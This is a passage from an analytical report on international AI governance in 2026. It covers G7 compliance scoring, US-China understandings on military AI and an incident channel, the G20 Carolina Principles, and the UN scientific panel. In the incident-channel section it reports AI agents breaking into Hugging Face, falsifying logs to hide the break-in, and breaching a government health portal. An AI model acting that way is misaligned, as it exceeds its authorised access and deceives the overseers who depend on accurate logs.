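On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Kirton counts this as only the second formal session at a G7 summit between leaders and company representatives, after one with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. France invited a company from each G7 country and one from India. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), Raphaël Bitter, another member of the Research Group, read the guest list as a sign of a wish to depend less on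 the United States.

The Europeans mainly wanted access to advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that American and European firms already relied on each other's technology and that the two financial systems were connected. The National reported that European governments were lobbying for recognition as "trusted partners", a status that might go to countries or to companies. Partners could use the models to defend against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes the scheme as a possible way around the American restrictions.

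The executives wanted common standards. Altman called for an international forum of democratic countries, and Hassabis for a standards body led by the United States in close cooperation with other democracies. According to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Canadian prime minister Mark Carney compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor the financial system. Carney once chaired the board. Chris Lehane, also of OpenAI, told reporters he hoped standards would help secure continued access to frontier models.

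Lehane's remark shows how the two ideas fit together. Governments that accepted the standards would get the models, and the companies would avoid different rules in each country. The United States could enforce the standards by withholding access from a partner that ignored them, but its partners would have no comparable way to pressure the United States or its companies. Such a body might restrain the countries that import frontier AI considerably more than those that build it.

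Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and compliance should be compulsory. The commentary cites two precedents, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created to combat money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It wrongly credits G7 leaders with founding the Basel Committee after 2008; central bank governors set it up in 1974. The recommendation is reasonable, but the commentary doesn't explain why Washington would let others enforce rules against its own companies.

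### What the leaders actually adopted

President Emmanuel Macron announced at the close of the summit that the leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements. The titles he listed range from cancer to drug trafficking, but none is devoted to frontier AI. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported that leaders had discussed access to advanced systems without agreeing on a joint declaration.

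The G7 leaders' agreement on frontier AI takes up one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), between passages on international financial institutions and quantum technology. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and potential risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group, "as appropriate", to share more information and identify best practices. They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with existing G7 groups.

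A single meeting would satisfy the first request. The second lets the experts decide whether to do anything, and the third is only encouragement. The leaders set no deadline and did not ask anyone to report back to them. Their requests concern officials, so a developer's decision to release a model would not affect whether the G7 had kept its word. techpartner.news reported that leaders had tasked officials with "assessing" the effects of frontier models, which is rather stronger than the adopted wording.

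A more promising phrase appears in a different statement, the G7 leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors, which refers to impartial evaluations and "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models". Bitter quotes the phrase as something the leaders agreed on, which makes it sound like a plan to test frontier models. But he omits the end of the sentence, which limits the purpose to measuring the effect on minors' safety. The leaders also wrote only that research "benefits from" such standards, although they promised to support the research. They asked ministers to assess progress on this work by the end of 2026, and they could have set a similar deadline for frontier AI.

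Macron went considerably further in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He said the participants had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards and share information on security, and that ministers would meet in September to complete the work. This is a readout, one government's account of a meeting. The participants may really have agreed to this, but the leaders had issued no declaration on the platform, so another government could give a different account.

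### After the summit

The American restrictions ended within three weeks. The Commerce Department first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, credited two weeks of work with Anthropic. The allies' customers regained access through a negotiation between one company and one government, and they could lose it again in the same way. During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Altman objected to officials "picking the customers".

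In mid-July, Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme as a reported initiative. Four of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September had sent executives to the lunch at Évian, but the other G7 governments have no part in that accord. The OECD published most of its new batch of developers' reports on 2 October. France holds the G7 presidency until the end of the year. The United States, whose cooperation any standards body would need most, takes over in 2027 and will then set the G7's agenda.

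### How the compliance score works

Since 1996 the G7 Research Group has published annual reports on whether members do what they promised. The latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers the period from the day after the summit to 1 June 2026. Volunteer analysts search public documents and news reports for relevant actions, then score each of the eight members (seven countries and the EU) on each commitment. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance or work in progress 0, and failure or contrary action −1.

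The group converts an average score into a percentage by adding one and dividing by two. On the promise to sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms, six members scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average is 6/8, or +0.75, and (0.75 + 1)/2 gives 88 per cent after rounding. The overall average for Kananaskis, across 20 commitments, was +0.61, or 80 per cent by the same method.

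The 80 per cent score counts partial compliance as half, so it overstates the share of promises that members fully kept. A government that started on every commitment but finished none would score 50 per cent. Of the 160 individual scores in the report, 106 are +1, 45 are 0 and nine are −1, so members fully complied in 66 per cent of cases.

The six digital commitments did better than the rest, averaging 91 per cent.

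| Commitment | Members at +1 | Members at 0 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close digital divides with developing countries | 7 | 1 | 94 |
| Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 6 | 2 | 88 |
| Promote investment in quantum technology | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Promote protection of data against quantum computers | 6 | 2 | 88 |
| Support training for quantum jobs | 6 | 2 | 88 |
| Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 6 | 2 | 88 |

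Three of these commitments are about quantum technology and two are about using more AI. None limits the risks of frontier models or requires anything of the companies that build them. Kirton nevertheless cites the 91 per cent to support his claim that the G7 is a "proven performer" in inventing the governance of AI and quantum technology. It supports only the much narrower claim that members were good at promoting technologies they already wanted to promote. Over a longer period, Scott reports in *G7 France*, compliance averaged only 74 per cent for the 22 digital commitments assessed, slightly below the G7's overall 78 per cent.

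### How much the score can show

The Research Group selected 20 of the Kananaskis summit's 148 commitments. It calls these 20 priority commitments and says they reflect the breadth of the agenda. The selection may be fair, but it is not random, and a different 20 could have produced a noticeably different average. The result is therefore not a reliable measure of the other 128.

The wording of a promise also affects how easily a government can earn a +1. In the full report, "promote" can include supporting or renewing old efforts, so the analysts do not require a new initiative. To earn +1 on the quantum training commitment, a member had to address both women and communities left behind by globalisation, take at least three strong actions, and support at least three of four kinds of training or skills. But the first item of evidence for Canada's +1 is a grant of about 656,000 Canadian dollars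 to help women with episodic disabilities at work, which has no evident connection with quantum technology.

The lowest score, 31 per cent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard. No member fully complied. The promise to enhance border management, which governments can satisfy in many ways, earned 100 per cent. Two examples cannot establish a rule, and a roadmap may need more than a year, but the difference suggests that leaders can raise their average score by making vague promises. Later research examines that problem more generally.

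The most serious limitation is that the analysts record what governments did after the summit without estimating what they would have done anyway. A government can therefore score +1 even if the summit changed nothing. For example, a ministry may announce in August a programme it had planned since January, and its government will still receive credit. Isolating the summit's influence would require a comparison, perhaps with similar countries outside the G7 or with the same government's plans before the meeting.

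The Research Group says in its defence that it makes an informal institution's work more transparent and gives others data to analyse. It publishes its definitions and evidence in a 671-page report and offers to revise scores when someone supplies better information. It receives no direct funding for this. The scores are not always favourable to the G7, since the average fell from 96 per cent for the 2023 Hiroshima summit to 80 per cent for Kananaskis. Without the group, outsiders who wanted to know what happened to a G7 promise would often have to gather all the evidence themselves.

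Leaders have sometimes paid attention to these scores. When Angela Merkel hosted the 2015 summit, she quoted the University of Toronto's figure of about 80 per cent, noted that Germany had done "pretty well" with 87 per cent, and said that members would check their progress again the next year. This is about as well as reputational accountability can work, but the method is limited because leaders with good scores are far more likely to mention them than leaders with bad ones.

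G7 governments also report on themselves. At L'Aquila in 2009, leaders of what was then the G8 agreed to account for their development promises, and Canada published the first full report for the Muskoka summit the following year. Government officials prepare these reports. They are less independent than the Toronto volunteers but have better access to internal figures. The first report acknowledged that donors had fallen short of the aid increases they had promised at Gleneagles in 2005. The shortfall would have been hard to deny, because the promise was a sum of money and the OECD publishes statistics on what each donor spends. The official reports still deal mainly with development. If the G7 extended them to frontier AI, officials could record whether finance ministers had held the discussion that leaders requested at Évian, but they would have no target against which to measure the result.

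## Meetings between the American and Chinese presidents on AI

The American and Chinese presidents have reached several understandings on AI since 2023, and the evidence for them varies widely. When the presidents meet, each government usually publishes its own readout, and sometimes the only source for a promise is one official's description of it. G7 leaders, by contrast, adopt a common text, which the Toronto volunteers can compare with what governments do afterwards.

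| Meeting | Understanding on AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Officials will hold talks on AI | Separate accounts from both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching accounts from both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A statement by China's foreign ministry |
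| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue, and a channel for reporting incidents | Nearly identical passages in an American and a Chinese document |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans stay involved in military decisions | A television interview with the US Treasury secretary |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | President Trump's remarks to reporters |

### From Woodside to Lima

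Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, two weeks after the Bletchley summit and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai traces the two governments' dialogue on AI to this meeting. The officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Neither government has announced that a second round took place before Biden left office.

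In Lima, Biden and Xi went further. The White House and China's foreign ministry both reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both accounts also included a statement that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but this wording is too vague for anyone to show a breach.

The nuclear commitment is more specific, since a country that let software order a launch would clearly break it. But it covers only the final decision, so an AI system could still interpret the radar data, warn of an incoming strike and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to choose might have little basis for overruling the recommendation.

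The United States had already adopted a similar rule for itself in 2022, so the Lima commitment required very little change from Washington. It mattered mainly because China had now said the same thing in public. Neither government set up a body to follow up on the commitment, and Biden left office two months later.

### Beijing and Washington

Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in answer to a question that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. By July the two sides were planning talks for September, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first under the Trump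 administration. The previous official round was held in Geneva, 28 months before the planned September talks.

Economic officials held the September talks. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led for the Americans, and China's commerce ministry confirmed that its senior trade negotiators took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*. These officials have access to both presidents that a science ministry might lack. They also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks on AI. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it by only two months.

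Xi arrived in Washington later that week. He said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written on social media the same day that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) presented the post as a refusal to negotiate limits on development.

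The documents that followed are much more alike than the speeches. The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
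| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials almost certainly worked from a shared draft, since two governments are unlikely to write such similar sentences independently. The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text records an agreement to create it. The difference between "by November" and "in November" is trivial.

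The difference between "SI" and "AI" may matter more. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and his administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry stopped short of agreeing, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter and seek consensus, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that did not want to report an embarrassing failure could argue that the system involved was not advanced enough to count.

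China also announced in its readout that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the readout as one page long and light on details. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was ahead by a year or more.

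### Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the United States had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue with China". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, took this to mean that the dialogue had started. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This would be useful even between rivals, since each could apply at home what it learned without trusting the other. But Bessent was describing an expectation rather than an agreed agenda, and it remains unclear whether officials held the exchange planned for November.

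Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways that differ in meaning.

1. Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would cover a drone picking its own target in the middle of a battle.
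2. SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would permit autonomy in minor actions, and somebody would have to decide which actions are major.
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." On this version, a commander could order an offensive and leave every later choice to software.

All three are weaker in one respect than the Lima commitment, which required human control. A person who watches a screen and approves each recommendation in two seconds is involved but hardly in control. Press coverage quickly dropped the distinction. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) uses "control" in its headline but quotes Bessent as saying "involved".

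Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), drawing on the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Rediff renders the first phrase as "security risks", probably because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In both versions, the sentence gives Xi's view of what the countries should do. It does not record Trump's agreement or mention military decisions.

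Trump gave another account of the outcome. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters on 20 November, adding that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had said the Department of Justice was enough of a guardrail. The change did not extend to global regulation of AI, which he spoke against on the day he met Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*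 (2026).

The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text on military AI, and the White House did not answer a request for further comment before Frudd's article appeared. They could have produced a joint text. On the same day in the same city, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but China has not publicly adopted his wording. It could therefore deny having accepted any of the three versions, and nobody outside the room could prove otherwise.

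### What an incident channel would need

The most practical result of these meetings is the channel for AI incidents, which some commentators have likened to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. An incident channel is more demanding than a hotline, which carries whatever leaders choose to say, because it requires each government to warn the other about dangers the other may not yet know of.

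The two sides would first have to define an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports different answers from several specialists. Paul Triolo, of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

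During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo's test would cover this incident, but Chan's might not, because the harm may have been too small. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there, and a channel limited to events in America and China would not cover that breach. Bessent said on CNBC that any SI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". If he meant this literally, he was not counting the attack on Hugging Face, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask what the Americans intended to report.

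The channel also needs contacts with enough technical knowledge who can receive a warning at any hour and know whom to alert. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thought communication about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

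A duty to notify the other government is probably the hardest part to agree on. Because companies run the systems, each government would first need domestic rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents, as Triolo pointed out. The two sides would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning. A company may also learn the facts late itself if logs are falsified, as they were at Hugging Face. Without a duty to notify, a government can stay silent when the news is awkward, which is often when the other side most needs to know.

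Finally, the governments would have to protect secrets, because a full account of how an agent escaped its controls could show a rival what the model can do and which defences failed. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. They could perhaps agree to restrict a first warning to the affected systems, the time and the steps needed to limit the damage. Trump's reluctance to "open it up" makes a limit like this almost unavoidable.

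The governments did not publish the channel's terms when they announced it. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), the White House document does not identify the agencies that would run the channel, a procedure for using it or the types of incident it would cover. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that there was no starting date or indication of what information each side would share. Bessent came closest to a definition when he said before the summit that the talks covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. In his November speech, he still spoke of a channel that the two sides had agreed to establish, and press reports of the speech contain none of the missing terms.

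### Whether such understandings matter

The best argument for these meetings is that officials act on them. In May the presidents agreed to a dialogue, in September their negotiators held talks, and by the end of that month both governments had committed in writing to a dialogue and an incident channel. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry probably would not have discussed rogue AI agents if their presidents had not told them to. Frequent meetings keep pressure on officials to act, and Trump and Xi expected to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

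Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the Washington summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy could make it. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Leaders have sometimes achieved a lot without a treaty, as when the United States and the Soviet Union made reciprocal pledges in 1991 to withdraw nuclear weapons.

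The Woodside summit also led to talks, but they lapsed, apparently after a single round. Officials under Trump later agreed to hold a dialogue that their predecessors had already agreed to. The new dialogue is more likely to last if it gets staff and a fixed schedule. Until then, it depends on both presidents wanting it to continue.

Competition is the other main reason for doubt. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The meeting was friendly, but Trump returned home saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. In ABC News' *Is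 the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because they value AI for competition.

Bessent says that keeping a human involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". This is partly right. Neither country gains from a war that software starts by mistake, so each has a selfish reason to keep the promise. But the advantage of autonomous weapons is often speed, and a military that waits for human approval may fear losing to one that doesn't. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Those plans might be compatible with Bessent's third version of the understanding,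 but would be much harder to reconcile with the first.

For now, each side judges its own conduct. No inspector can visit a command centre to check whether a person approved a strike, and satellite images cannot show it. Later research on verifying limits on AI may help, but nothing agreed in Shenzhen provides for it. A domestic law would bind at least one party more firmly. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI, but Congress had passed neither when Frudd wrote in November.

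Failure to use the incident channel would sometimes be easier to detect. If an AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, investigators might trace it, and the victim's government would know whether anyone had called. If nobody had, it could withhold its own warnings or suspend the dialogue, which is the sort of peer accountability that Grant and Keohane describe. But it could not fairly accuse the other side of breaking a promise, because the September texts promise only to set up a channel and don't commit either side to using it.

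## The G20 and the United Nations

An understanding between the United States and China covers only those two governments. The G20 and the United Nations include both, along with many developing countries that build no frontier models but will be affected by them. The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and the UN has 193 member states.

### The G20 principles of 2019

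G20 leaders first took up "human-centered" AI at Buenos Aires in 2018, according to the G20 Research Group, which rates members' compliance much as its sister group in Toronto does for the G7. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, trade and digital economy ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles, which drew on principles the OECD had just agreed. Leaders, including Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, welcomed them at Osaka later that month.

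Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, be explainable, and stay secure and safe throughout its use. Those who build or run a system should be accountable for how it works. The principles are not binding, and they apply equally to an email filter and the most capable model.

The Research Group later checked how well members had kept a commitment on AI from the 2021 Rome summit, and gave them an interim average of +0.30, or 65 per cent. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Russia and Mexico scored 0. South Africa, which made AI a priority of its 2025 presidency, scored −1.

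### From Johannesburg to Chapel Hill

South Africa was the first African country to hold the G20 presidency, and it gave AI and data governance one of its three task forces. Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, alleging that his hosts persecuted the country's white minority. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reported that the other members drafted a declaration without American officials and adopted it on the first day. The declaration covered the climate crisis and the debts of poor countries, in language the United States had long opposed. A White House official called the process "shameful".

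President Cyril Ramaphosa spoke of "overwhelming consensus", although the United States, the largest economy, rejects the text. An agreement among the other members may still be worth having on climate or debt, but a G20 promise about frontier AI that left out the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

The United States took over the presidency the next month and cut the agenda. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that Brazil ran 22 working groups in 2024 and that the United States kept four, on growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade. AI belongs to the innovation group. The United States also excluded South Africa from the 2026 summit. A host can do this because the G20 has no legal criteria for membership, as the Polish broadcaster RMF24 points out.

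On 1 September, G20 ministers began a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A White House official told Reuters beforehand that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation against public trust and safety. At the meeting, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told governments to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", Outlook Business reported in *The US has urged G20 nations to avoid introducing new AI regulations*.

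The ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, says the document calls on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such call. In the closest passages, ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to reserve new regulation for gaps that existing law cannot adequately address. They also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology, while allowing for international discussions. A government could set up an AI regulator and still claim to follow these passages. The United States may have dropped its request in order to get an agreement, or someone may have described the text to reporters as stronger than it is.

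They still got much of what they wanted. Stan argues that governments use G20 language as a reference point when they act at home, and an opponent of a new AI agency could now cite the passage on existing rules. But the principles would be almost impossible to break. Each list begins "We aim to", and ministers set no dates or numerical targets and named nobody to check progress. Ministers promised even less on companies. The G20 (2026) invites firms and universities to support a set of AI objectives for the workforce through a voluntary compact.

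The meeting took place seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither the principles nor the longer *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) mentions AI agents or cyberattacks. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg afterwards that governments should prepare together for attacks by rogue models, but that agreement among so many countries was not easy. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not hypothetical harm. A break-in by AI agents was already an actual harm by September, so his advice was no longer much of an argument against regulating such attacks.

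Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that all G20 nations had endorsed the Carolina Principles, but the ministers described themselves only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and South Africa was probably not among them. China and Russia did agree. China's support is less impressive given its conduct at the finance ministers' meeting, where it objected to parts of a statement on trade imbalances and the other members backed the statement without it, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. China evidently withholds its consent when a text would hurt its interests, which the Carolina Principles did not do.

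### What is planned for Miami

G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a Miami-area resort that the president's family owns, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The American presidency lists innovation in AI and emerging technologies as one of its three priorities, alongside deregulation and energy supply. Ministers will present the Carolina Principles to leaders for formal adoption, which would make the principles a leaders' commitment but no more specific.

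Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects delegations from 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. The United States has not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, who regularly attend. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026), citing Reuters, links the decision to a US effort to trim an agenda that Washington considers unwieldy. Neither organisation supervises AI developers, but unlike the G20, both have the staff to carry out decisions.

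The sherpas have been negotiating the leaders' declaration in private. According to two delegates cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), the Americans were pressing at the end of June to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender. One delegate said the Americans regarded the summit as a "pretty backdrop" for a photograph of Trump and Xi. Both delegates spoke anonymously and evidently disliked the American approach, and they were describing an early stage of the drafting.

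Trump said on 4 December that he did not expect Vladimir Putin to attend but that Russia and China would be represented. He is planning a separate meeting with Xi, according to enikos.gr's *G20* (2026). If the two discuss frontier AI there, the other G20 members will have to rely on readouts, much as they did after Shenzhen.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans a summit in Manchester that November. According to InfoCom, it has unofficially indicated that it plans to invite the IMF and the World Bank again. InfoCom lists public debt, reform of the international financial system, private investment and development banks as possible British priorities. The list does not include AI, although Britain started the AI summits.

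### A leaders' mandate at the United Nations

The UN's work on AI began when an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. World leaders accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) trace this history in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

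The compact is not legally binding either, but leaders promised in it to create a UN panel and dialogue, and anybody could check whether they did. The United States changed its president and its AI policy between the promise and the resolution, and the work still went ahead. This is one of the more successful promises that leaders have made about AI, judged by whether it survived a change of leader.

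Leaders did not stay as interested. Camelli and de Mooij note that the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget and therefore depends on voluntary contributions and help from existing UN bodies. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, and the European Commission sent a director-general. Officials at this level can explain a policy, but they cannot make deals across ministries as leaders can.

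The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July 2026, comes closest to securing leaders' continuing attention. It has about 44 members and brings together heads of state and government from countries including Rwanda, Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore with technology executives and heads of UN agencies. Its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This is a sensible aim for those countries, but it does not address the control of frontier models, and the American and Chinese presidents are not among the leaders named as members.

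### The scientific panel

Under Resolution 79/325, the UN secretary-general recommends 40 members for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly approved the first panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The G20 decides by consensus, so American opposition could have blocked the panel there.

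The panel elected Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs. They presented its first report, a preliminary one, in Geneva in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise the findings:

- The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent.
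- The capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.
- Flattery by chatbots has links to severe harm to users' mental health.
- Countries are divided by their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it.

The panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to make good policy, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

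The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. The choice is defensible, because governments that disagree about regulation can still accept a common account of the facts, and a panel that told Washington what to do would give it an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the panel's work. But recommendations also let outsiders ask a government why it rejected them, and without them the panel's readers have to work out for themselves what a government should have done.

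No government has to read the report or respond to it. Delegates can discuss it at the Global Dialogue, and the next edition will inform the second session. In Bovens's terms, the panel supplies information, but no one is called to account. The General Assembly could ask each member state to reply in writing within, say, six months, which would take little effort and keep the panel neutral.

### Two days in Geneva

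The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI summit. Governments met with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres warned against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, proposed a pledge on child safety, and called for controls on autonomous weapons.

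Member states designed the Dialogue as a place to exchange views, so it could not produce a treaty or even a negotiated declaration. Its main products were a public discussion of the panel's report and a record of what different groups wanted. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of consultations. Only governments ranked capacity building first, by which they meant things like skills, infrastructure and public institutions. Most other groups put safety first.

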